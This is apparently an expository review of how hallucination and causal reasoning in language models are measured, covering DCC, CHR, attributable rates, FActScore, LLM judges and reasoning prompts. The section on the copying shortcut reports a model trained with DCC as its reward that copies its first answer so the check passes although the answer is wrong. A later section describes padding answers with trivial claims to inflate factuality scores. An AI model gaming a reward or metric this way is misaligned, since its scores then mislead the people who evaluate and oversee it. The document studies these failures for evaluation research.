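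It is unclear how much of the gain comes from reasoning about interventions, because neither comparison method drew repeated samples. Sampling several ordinary answers and keeping the most common one also raises accuracy on GSM8K, so a fair comparison would give that method the same number of attempts. The losses on CruxEval show that sampling until there is a match does not always improve results. Lin and colleagues think some models could not invent a sensible further change to those questions because they already contained a counterfactual.

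### The copying shortcut

All three steps are in one response, so the model can see its first answer when it writes the third, and the easiest way to make the two match is to copy the first. Lin and colleagues identify this as a risk when they train a model with DCC as the reward, since the model may learn only that matching answers are rewarded.

They demonstrate the problem using Llama 3.2 3B, which they deliberately trained for longer than usual. In the question, Randolph is 55 and five years older than Sydney. He reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney; otherwise the answer is 0. The model treated 55 as at least 63 and answered 55. It then changed the rule so that Randolph might give a random number, and answered that his age could not be determined. In the third step, it restated the new rule instead of undoing it, and answered 55 again. DCC was 1, although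 the first answer was wrong and the model never reversed the change.

Lin and colleagues recommend stopping the training early. For applications where copying matters more, they suggest running the steps as separate responses, each of which receives only the answer from the step before. This takes more computation, but the model then writes the third response without direct access to the first. Resampling may also encourage copying, though more mildly, even without training, because it keeps responses in which the model copied its answer and discards failures in which it didn't copy. Separate responses would reduce copying but wouldn't help with the bridge example, in which the model answers from the same false belief each time.

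### Links that aren't there

When asked whether one event caused another, many models tend to say yes. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (Zhao and Yan, 2026) calls this causal hallucination and measures it by asking models whether two marked events in a news sentence are causally related.

CHR = accuracy on linked pairs − accuracy on unlinked pairs

A model that answers yes to everything gets all the linked pairs right and all the unlinked ones wrong, so its CHR is 100. A negative CHR means the model misses real links more often than it reports false ones.

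A CHR of 0 is the ideal, but it is easy to reach. A perfect model scores 100 − 100 = 0. A model that flips a coin scores 50 − 50 = 0, and one that gets every pair wrong scores 0 − 0 = 0. CHR therefore needs a second number beside it, and Zhao and Yan report mean accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of pair. The two numbers together are enough to recover the separate accuracies:

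accuracy on linked pairs = mean accuracy + CHR/2

accuracy on unlinked pairs = mean accuracy − CHR/2

The following results are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on the EventStoryLine dataset. All figures are percentages, and the formulas above give the last two columns.

| Method | CHR | Mean accuracy | Linked pairs correct | Unlinked pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.54 | 52.97 | 94.7 | 11.2 |
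| Step-by-step prompt | 69.77 | 51.48 | 86.4 | 16.6 |
| Dr.ECI (causal prompts) | 100.00 | 50.00 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| MuTQA | 46.03 | 28.82 | 51.8 | 5.8 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning | 6.26 | 66.00 | 69.1 | 62.9 |
| Coin flip | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The step-by-step prompt lowered CHR by almost 14 points, but mostly by making the model miss links it had previously found. Accuracy rose by 5.4 points on unlinked pairs and fell by 8.4 on linked ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on the mix of questions. The test data contain 3,184 linked pairs and 14,814 unlinked ones, so the prompt reduced total errors by removing roughly 800 false links while adding about 270 missed ones. On a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, it would have increased total errors.

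The baseline may also have involved some reasoning. In a sample question, Zhao and Yan ask the original model for a complete explanation before its answer. If they used the same wording throughout, the first two rows of the table compare two prompts that both include a request for reasoning.

Dr.ECI builds its prompts on principles of causal inference, so it directly tests causal prompting. When Zhao and Yan ran it with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, in place of the one Dr.ECI originally used, the model called every pair causal. This is a clear case in which asking about causes produced more false causal claims, though the result may not carry over to more capable models.

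MuTQA, another existing method tested on the same small model, shows the weakness of CHR most clearly. It nearly halved CHR while making the model less accurate on both kinds of pair. CHR fell only because accuracy dropped more on the linked pairs than on the others. Mean accuracy was 28.82%, well below a coin flip, so the model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

Fine-tuning worked much better than any of the prompts. Zhao and Yan had Llama 3.1-8B write long explanations for pairs in the training data and kept those that reached the right answer. They then had the small model rewrite these in its own words and trained it on the rewritten versions. In their preliminary tests, longer explanations helped more. Training on explanations of about 242 tokens (chunks of text) lowered CHR to 59.79, and training on explanations of 482 tokens lowered it to 30.60. In the main comparison,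 training on yes-or-no labels alone lowered it only to 66.67.

Even so, the fine-tuned model classified 37.13% of unlinked pairs as causal. Because unlinked pairs are so common in the data, this produced about 5,500 false links, compared with about 2,200 correct ones. Roughly seven in ten of the causal links it predicted were false, and its CHR was close to zero.

The improvement also appeared on two other datasets, Causal-TimeBank and MAVEN-ERE, where CHR fell from about 85 to about 11 and mean accuracy rose from around 52% to 67% and 65% respectively. On pairs of events in different sentences, CHR fell from 54.52 to 1.41 and mean accuracy rose from 59.76% to 69.85%. The model still wrongly predicted a link for about 31% of the unlinked pairs.

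Zhao and Yan then tried to mislead the fine-tuned model by telling it that each linked pair was unlinked and each unlinked pair was linked. Mean accuracy fell only from 66.00% to 63.08%, which suggests that what the model had learned was fairly robust. But CHR improved from 6.26 to 2.26. Judged by CHR alone, giving the model false information about every question would count as reducing causal hallucination, even though it lowered accuracy.

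### More cautious or more accurate?

*Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework and Actual Causality* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the absolute value of the same difference and calls it the causal bias index. It also reports the sign of the difference, with a plus for invented links and a minus for missed ones. Its test sets, also drawn from EventStoryLine, contain equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. The table gives the signed difference in percentage points and accuracy in per cent.

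| Model and length of text | Difference, direct | Difference, step-by-step | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, under 300 words | +4.2 | −46.5 | 70.6 | 67.2 |
| GPT-3.5, 300–600 words | +20.3 | −31.7 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| GPT-3.5, 600–1,000 words | +46.8 | +5.7 | 64.1 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, under 300 words | −49.3 | −54.5 | 64.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, 600–1,000 words | −12.3 | −17.8 | 71.3 | 70.6 |

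In every row, the step-by-step prompt made the model more likely to answer no. GPT-3.5 had been inventing links on long texts, and the prompt nearly removed its bias towards them. On short texts, the prompt made a nearly balanced model miss many real links. Accuracy changed by less than four points each time. The simplest reading is that the prompt made the models less likely to call anything a cause, but not much better at telling which events were linked.

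A prompt could reduce causal hallucination by making a model more reluctant to assert causes, but the model would then also leave out true ones. Qwen2.5-14B often answered that the context was too limited to judge and then concluded that there was no causal link, even where people could find one from the same text.

Zhao and colleagues had more success with a different causal prompt. Besides asking whether the earlier event led to the later one, they asked separately whether the later event would still have happened without it. They put both questions to GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-14B five times each and inferred a link if the later event was more probable with the earlier one than without it. On the sets sorted by text length, this method averaged 72.5% accuracy and a bias index of 11.6. A simple vote between the two models reached 69.1% and 28.7, so combining models with opposite biases does not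 explain the whole gain.

### Strong and weak influences

Most causal claims depend on circumstances. Heavy rain is more likely to flood the valley road if the reservoir is already full, and less likely to if the operators drained it the week before. In *Nuance Matters*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2024) call circumstances that make the effect more likely supporters and those that make it less likely defeaters. They define causal epistemic consistency as a model's ability to rank the supporters and defeaters it wrote the same way it ranked them when writing them.

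They gave each of 21 models 1,970 pairs of causes and effects, with one supporter and one defeater for each pair. The model wrote two weaker and two stronger versions of both, which made ten circumstances in a known order from the strongest defeater to the strongest supporter. The same model then had to rank the ten. Cui and colleagues compare the two orders with three kinds of score:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 45

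CGP = 1 − (supporter–defeater pairs in the wrong order) / 25

Kendall's tau (τ) covers all 45 pairs among the ten circumstances and runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. Cross-group position (CGP) covers only the 25 pairs made up of a supporter and a defeater. Intra-group clustering (IGC) measures how well the ranking keeps supporters and defeaters in separate blocks, with a maximum of 1.

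| Model | τ, all ten | τ, supporters only | τ, defeaters only | CGP | IGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.637 | 0.317 | 0.229 | 0.964 | 0.978 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.688 | 0.509 | 0.381 | 0.941 | 0.957 |
| Random ranking | −0.008 | −0.003 | 0.005 | 0.496 | 0.467 |

GPT-4o nearly always distinguished the circumstances it had written as supporters from the rest, but it was much less consistent about their strength. Its overall τ of 0.637 overstates its consistency about strength. A model that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered each group at random would get all 25 mixed pairs right and, on average, half of the other 20, for an average τ of 25/45, or 0.556.

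Cui and colleagues argue that circumstances a model ranks consistently are more reliable. The scores cannot test this, because they compare the model's rankings only with its own earlier answers. If a model gets an effect backwards, writing that draining the reservoir makes a flood more likely, and later ranks the drained reservoir among the supporters in the same position as before, it loses no points. Even if the model later ranks every supporter below every defeater, only CGP falls to 0. IGC stays at 1 because the two groups still form separate blocks.

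The ranking method also affects the scores. For the open models, Cui and colleagues also ranked each circumstance by the probability the model gave the effect after reading the cause and the circumstance. Scores were generally higher when they joined the two parts with "so" or "therefore" than with "because", although the events were the same. They suspect that "because" made the sentences less natural. If so, part of the measured inconsistency came from the grammar.

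## Attributable rates: counting the claims a source supports

A model can score well on consistency by repeating the same error, so detecting the error requires comparing its answers with something outside the model. The attributable rate (AR) is the share of claims that a source document supports. Ma and colleagues treat the remaining share, 1 − AR, as the rate of "factual hallucination", although AR measures faithfulness to the source.

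### The "according to" test

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test for whether a source P supports a statement s. A typical reader should agree that "According to P, s". In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and dates his first solo album to November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out passes the test, because a reader can work out his age from the dates.

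On its own, the sentence "He was 25 years old" cannot pass the test, because nobody can tell who "he" is. Raters therefore first check that they understand the sentence in its context, then judge whether the source supports its full meaning.

Some inferences are harder to judge. If a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, a reader must also know that the films make up the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy to confirm that the trilogy runs for 558 minutes. Causal chains are similarly difficult. The reservoir source never states that the rain flooded the valley road, but its first three sentences together imply it.

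Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is true, and they leave the quality of the source to other measures. A claim copied from the Mars document would therefore pass their test.

A test like this, applied strictly to a whole answer, gives the same result whether one claim is unsupported or all of them are. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) therefore scores each claim separately. It scores claims rather than sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

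Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had human annotators check the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, which fits the earlier argument about birthdays that appear once in the training data. Claims near the end of a biography were also less reliable than those near the start. A prompt that makes answers longer could therefore lower the rate even if it doesn't change the opening claims.

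### AR and AC

For a single answer:

AR = supported claims / all claims

AC = supported claims = AR × all claims

AC stands for attributable count. The reservoir answers score as follows:

| Answer | Claims | AC | Unsupported claims | AR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.6 |

Replacing Answer A with Answer B triples AC but also raises the number of hallucinations from zero to two. AC counts only supported claims, so a rise in AC isn't evidence of less hallucination unless we also know the total number of claims. This matters because Ma and colleagues' main results are AC values (GPT-4o's rises from 0.35 to 2.96 with their causal prompt).

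In the biographies, two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46. Alpaca therefore made roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported claims per biography, while Vicuna made roughly 18 supported and 27 unsupported. Vicuna is far better when judged by AC but far worse when judged by the number of unsupported claims.

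Multiplying the mean AR of several answers by their average number of claims can give the wrong AC. Answers A and B have a mean AR of 0.8 and an average of three claims, which gives an AC of 2.4, but the true average is 2. Ma and colleagues multiply AR by the average number of claims, so their formula needs a pooled AR, meaning all supported claims divided by all claims, which here is 4/6. Min and colleagues average the scores of separate answers, whereas *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open reimplementation, describes the score as pooled. Either method is reasonable, but pooling gives long answers more weight.

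An answer with no claims has an undefined AR (0/0). FActScore leaves out answers that decline the question. ChatGPT declined about 14% of the time, and Min and colleagues think this probably helped its score.

### Splitting the answer

Checking one biography by hand cost about four dollars, so most evaluators now use language models instead. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a typical procedure for splitting an answer. A model breaks each sentence into claims, replaces pronouns and incomplete names, and restores any relations of time, cause or comparison that the split removed. It then adds missing background and checks that each claim is specific enough to verify.

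Restoring the causal relations is essential for testing a causal prompt. Suppose a splitter turns "The flood closed the bridge" into "There was a flood" and "The bridge closed". This removes the false causal claim and leaves two claims that the source supports, so Answer B now has five supported claims out of six and its AR rises to 0.83. If the splitter keeps the original claim alongside the two fragments, AR is 5/7, or 0.71. *DecMetrics* (2025) makes the general point that splitting the same text into different numbers of claims produces different scores.

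*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested how well models split text into claims by comparing their claims with human-written ones for 635 sentences. The best method, which used Gemini 3 Pro and restored each sentence's context before splitting it, scored an F1 of 81.8 out of 100. F1 combines precision (the share of extracted claims that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct claims that the model extracted).

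Other extractors do worse. *Peerify* (2026) tested three on peer reviews of research papers. Precision was 87% to 89%, but recall ranged from 54% to 76%, and a model acting as judge rated only 33% to 52% of the claims as understandable on their own. One extractor produced 739 claims and another 2,464. With differences that large, AC depends as much on the extractor as on the answers.

*MedRAGChecker* (2026) reports on 50 sets of claims that a small model extracted from biomedical answers. In 12 of them, the model split one fact into two or more redundant claims. For example, it produced two slightly different versions of the claim that metformin reduces the liver's production of glucose. About 6% of the sets contained a claim that the answer never made. *MedRAGChecker* describes the redundant claims as harmless to answer-level metrics because they remain verifiable. They wouldn't change a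 single verdict on the whole answer, but they can change a rate. Counting Answer B's claim about the valley road twice raises its AR from 3/5 to 4/6.

A splitter can also correct a mistake in a claim while restating it. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by telling the model to copy every claim exactly, however implausible. The method extracts at most ten claims from an answer, so an AC based on it could not exceed ten.

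### Finding the evidence

The reservoir source is short enough to read in full. For a long document or the whole web, the evaluator must first find the relevant passage. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) uses each claim as a Google query and keeps up to ten results. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), an average answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims, and checking them takes about 100 seconds and 60 calls to models or the search engine.

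If the search misses the passage that supports a claim, the claim looks like a hallucination. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) replaced automatically retrieved documents with evidence that human annotators had chosen, and the language models' accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. Judging without any evidence can be even less accurate. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check InstructGPT's biographies from memory, it gave them a score of 82.1%, almost double the human score of 42.5%. When it had passages from Wikipedia, it gave them 47.6%.

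### Judging support

Evaluators also disagree about how to score claims that are neither clearly supported nor clearly wrong. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts claims into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual, and credits only the supported ones. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) gives half a point for partial support. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) counts a claim as an error only if it contradicts the source, and treats reasonable additions as neutral.

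These rules give Answer B three different scores, assuming that a judge grants partial support to the claim about the flood closing the bridge (the bridge did close) and treats the school as a neutral addition:

| Rule | Score of Answer B |
|---|---|
| Only full support counts | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Partial support counts as half | 3.5/5 = 0.7 |
| Everything but a contradiction is acceptable | 4/5 = 0.8 |

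Song and colleagues had human annotators check 320 claims from real answers against search results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 2.8%. The rest were inconclusive, usually because the results did not mention some part of the claim. The formula 1 − AR would give a hallucination rate of 45%, but the evidence contradicted only 9 of the 144 claims behind that figure. Some of the other 135 may also have been false, but AR cannot show how many.

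Irrelevant claims have a similar effect. Min and colleagues' annotators marked a large share of PerplexityAI's claims as irrelevant, often because it had copied unrelated search results. These claims count against the FActScore, and leaving them out would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5% to about 85%.

Even with an agreed rule, automated judges make many mistakes. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested judges for FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark in which models answer questions about documents of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer is grounded if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. People had rated 320 answers, and the precision and recall that Cheng and colleagues report for the two judges they chose imply these counts:

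| Judge | Grounded answers accepted | Ungrounded answers caught | Answers judged grounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 252 of 252 | 68 of 68 | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 | 64% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than half of the ungrounded answers. GPT-5 caught more of them but rejected over a quarter of the grounded ones. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the human raters more often (79%) than Gemini (76%) or GPT-5 (72%), but it would have caught no ungrounded answers. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded answers.

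Gemini's total of 77% is close to the human figure only because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Min and colleagues found a similar effect. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than a smaller model combined with a second checking method, but its errors mostly ran in one direction, so the combination often came closer to the human total. For InstructGPT's biographies, a judge that flipped a coin would have been 7.5 points off the human total.

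Judging errors also blur comparisons between prompts. If a judge makes errors at the same rates under both prompts, then:

measured change = true change × (share of grounded answers accepted + share of ungrounded answers caught − 1)

For GPT-5, the multiplier is 0.73 + 0.68 − 1, or about 0.4, so a true gain of ten points would be measured as about four. The assumption of equal error rates is also doubtful for causal prompts. An unsupported claim may look more convincing as part of a neat causal chain, and if the judge accepted more such claims, the measured rate would rise without any real improvement.

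### Trivial claims and short answers

A model can raise AR by adding supported claims, without removing any errors. Suppose Answer B made five more claims that the source supports: there was heavy rain, there is a reservoir, there is a spillway, the valley has a road, and the bridge was closed. AR would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and AC from 3 to 8, but the false claim about the bridge and the invented one about the school would remain.

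In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, to write biographies full of trivial or repeated facts. They then scored the biographies with and without a filter called Core.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
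| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 beat the ordinary Mistral biographies by 28 points while telling the reader almost nothing.

Core filters the list of claims before anyone checks them. It starts with statements that are true of nearly everyone with a biography, such as "this person exists". The less likely a claim is, given those statements, the more weight it gets. Core then selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight, allowing no claim that implies another in the set and limiting the share of claims that don't follow from the original text. In the padded version of Answer B, each of the five additions follows from one of the original claims, so Core should discard them and return AR to 0.6.

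In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues took ordinary summaries and made about half of the supported claims false. Adding enough trivial or repeated sentences raised the FActScore of these damaged summaries above that of the originals. With the Core filter, the damaged summaries never scored higher than the originals. Core depends on other models to judge which claims imply which, and it can also lower the scores of ordinary answers. On medical questions, it reduced Mistral's score from 83.4% to 71.3%.

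To avoid uninformative claims, Song and colleagues' method, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that someone could verify, and leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. SAFE, an earlier method, had extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim and had turned one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims. Human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's 93% of the time.

Filtering doesn't help with answers that are merely short. Answer A keeps its perfect AR even though it leaves out the rain, the reservoir and the bridge. VeriScore therefore adds a recall term, as do several later methods:

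precision = supported claims / all claims

recall = supported claims / K, with a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if no claim has support

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers in a domain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, describes K as the median number of supported claims, which is usually lower. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

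The reservoir source has four sentences, so take K = 4:

| Answer | Precision (AR) | Recall | F1@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

B now scores higher than A, despite its two hallucinations. That may be the right ranking for a user who wants a full account and will check it. But F1@K is unsuitable as a measure of hallucination, since a prompt could raise the score by adding three supported claims and two unsupported ones. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of declined questions alongside the rate. A reader can also use the number of claims and AR to calculate the number of unsupported claims.

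### What a supported claim leaves open

A source can support a claim that is false. In one of Min and colleagues' cases, Wikipedia credited a film producer with several awards in one place and a single award in another. The single award was correct, but PerplexityAI repeated the claim of several. The annotators marked that claim as unsupported, but a judge who saw only the mistaken sentence would have accepted it.

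AR also doesn't measure whether the model got the claim from the source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied systems that search for documents and cite them. A model may already know that Berlin is the capital of Germany, write that, and then cite a document that happens to agree. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and it accounted for up to 57% of citations in their experiments.

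They use "citation faithfulness" to mean that the document supports the statement and also influenced it. This is stricter than faithfulness to a source, which needs only support. Testing for influence requires an intervention, such as editing the document so that it names Bonn as Germany's capital and asking the question again. A model that relies on the document should change its answer.

Whether a source influenced a claim makes no difference when counting hallucinations in a given answer, because a post-rationalised claim is still supported. It matters more for predicting performance on new documents. A model might get a high AR because it had learned the documents' contents in training, and then do badly on documents that contradict its training data. Visible citations help little in telling whether a model used the documents or relied on its training. PerplexityAI gave citations for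 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

Finally, a fully supported answer may fail to answer the question. A model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. Cheng and colleagues use this example to explain why judges in FACTS Grounding check separately whether an answer addresses the request. Answers that don't are marked inaccurate, however well the document supports them.

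### Results on FACTS Grounding

Cheng and colleagues published these scores in December 2025. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the table is more useful for seeing how the benchmark behaves than for ranking current systems.

| Model | Answers both grounded and responsive |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
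| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at answering factual questions from memory (76.4% against 63.2%), but worse at keeping its answers to what a given document supports. Knowing more facts evidently doesn't make a model more faithful to its source. Doroshenko's March 2026 newsletter ranked a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, first on the memory and web search parts of the FACTS suite, but didn't include a grounding score.

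FACTS scores look low partly because one unsupported claim is enough to fail an answer. Suppose every answer made 23 claims and each claim independently had a 98.5% chance of being supported. The attributable rate (AR) would be 0.985, but only about 71% of the answers would be fully grounded. A FACTS score of 70% is therefore possible even with a very high AR.

Scores also depend on the choice of judges. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a self-reported score of 87.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the original benchmark. The second version kept the same prompts but changed the judges and their instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%. Most of that difference probably comes from the judging.

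By itself, FACTS Grounding would also be a poor test of causal prompting. It was designed to avoid questions that require mathematical or logical reasoning, so it contains few of the questions where reasoning about causes should help most.

### Attributable to a source or to a cause

Epidemiologists use "attributable" in a different sense. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 people who drink from a contaminated well fall ill, compared with 5 in every 1,000 who don't, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The well then accounts for 15 of every 20 cases among the drinkers, so 75% of those cases are attributable to it. The calculation depends on a comparison with people who did not drink the water.

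AR needs only one set of answers and one source, and a claim copied from the source counts as attributable regardless of why the model copied it. Ma and colleagues conflate this kind of attribution with causal attribution. They present AR as an adaptation of measures that causal researchers use to decide whether an intervention produced an outcome, and they cite work on causality alongside Rashkin and colleagues, whose test covers only whether a source supports a claim.

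An attributable rate (AR) of 0.9 under a causal prompt means that the source supports 90% of the claims. The rate might have been 0.9 under a direct prompt too, so AR alone can't show that the causal prompt reduced hallucination. The prevented fraction compares the two prompts.

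## Prompts that ask a model to reason, in general and about causes

A causal prompt makes a model reason before it answers and steers that reasoning towards causes. If it produces fewer errors than a direct prompt, the improvement may come entirely from reasoning before answering. To show that the focus on causes helps, a causal prompt must also produce fewer errors than a step-by-step prompt, which in its best-known form just adds "Let's think step by step" to the question.

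Many of the measurements below come from a model's built-in reasoning mode, which users switch on in the settings. Developers train models specifically for this mode, so its effects may differ from those of a prompt that asks the model to reason. In both cases the model writes out its reasoning before answering, and how much this helps depends on whether it has to recall a fact, calculate something or use a document.

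### Recalling facts

Models have learned more facts than their direct answers suggest. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the fact and checked whether it could supply the rest. They counted the fact as recalled only if the model answered each of four differently worded questions about it correctly more than half the time.

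GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not recall 25–33%. A model might have stored the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club and still fail to say which band played its first gig there. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. Models have probably stored a smaller share of obscure facts that don't appear in Wikipedia.

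*Thinking to Recall* (2026) offers two explanations for why reasoning can help a model answer correctly. Writing more text gives the model more computation before it answers, and recalling related facts can lead it to the right answer. The study also found that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is less likely to be correct.

Reasoning corrects some answers but makes some right answers wrong. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For the 8B model, reasoning turned 11.7% of all answers from wrong to right and 7.5% from right to wrong, a net gain of 4.2 points. For the 32B model, the figures were 10.2% and 6.3%. When an answer went from right to wrong, the reasoning often contained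 phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can give different answers when the same prompt is run twice.

Reasoning can also change how often a model declines to answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) reports correct and wrong answers separately for SimpleQA, and the rest of the table is calculated from those two figures. The table gives percentages, first with reasoning off, then with it on.

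| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 | 55 → 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 | 85 → 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 | 70 → 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 | 62 → 64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 | 95 → 90 |
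| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 | 92 → 91 |

GPT-5 improved in every respect. Qwen3-8B had the largest fall in false answers, 47 points, but it declined to answer far more often and got slightly fewer questions right. That is still useful to someone who prefers no answer to a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted more questions and got about the same share of them wrong, so they gave more false answers.

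Once a model is reasoning, longer reasoning rarely helps with recall. Across 14 models, Zhao and colleagues found no consistent gain in accuracy from longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's rate of false answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its average reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The rate for gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, rose by 25 points, and 95% of its new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned less. In one case, its reasoning started with a guess that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", added false supporting details, and ended "fairly sure" of the same wrong year.

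Questions that combine several facts benefit much more from reasoning. An example from FRAMES, another benchmark in the study, is "What Pink Floyd album came out the year Pablo Picasso died?" A model may know both dates and still need an intermediate step to connect them. GPT-5's accuracy on FRAMES rose from 14.6% to 64.9% with reasoning. The share of questions it answered wrongly also rose, from 10.4% to 15.4%, because it declined far fewer questions. But the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 42% to 19%.

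How developers trained the model matters too. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. Models trained first on examples of reasoning and then by reinforcement learning (practice with rewards for correct answers) recalled slightly more facts than their counterparts. Qwen3-32B, which can run in either mode, scored 61.1% on TriviaQA without reasoning and 65.1% with it. Most models trained with only one of the two stages did worse than their counterparts. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning alone, scored 15.5%, against 45.4% for the model it started from. These losses reflect changes to the model itself, so they are weak evidence of how a reasoning prompt would affect an unchanged model.

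Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested prompts directly on small open models. With a step-by-step prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's score on TriviaQA rose from 79.4% to 81.6% when they scored answers by matching text, but fell from 85.6% to 85.2% when they scored them by comparing meanings. On PopQA, which asks about lesser-known people and things, the text-matching score rose from 30.3% to 35.1% and the meaning-based score from 48.6% to 65.3%. The size of the benefit evidently depends on the scoring method as well as the questions.

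The remaining errors may also be harder to detect. Cheng and colleagues ran several automatic detectors on the answers. In 440 of 768 comparisons (57%), the detectors were less accurate at spotting false answers when the model had been given a reasoning prompt instead of a direct one. That is only modestly above the half or so expected if the prompt had no effect. Accuracy fell most for detectors that ask the model how sure it is. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, one model wrote that it was relying on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", gave the wrong film, and raised its stated certainty from 0.2 to 1.0. Detectors that sample several answers and compare them were less affected.

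### Calculating

Reasoning helps most with calculation, as in the earlier example of counting letters. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this by switching off models' reasoning mode and adding the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning". On the mathematics problems of GSM8K and MATH, average accuracy across five models was about 15 points lower than with the mode switched off alone. The instruction only partly worked, since 62% of the answers still contained visible reasoning.

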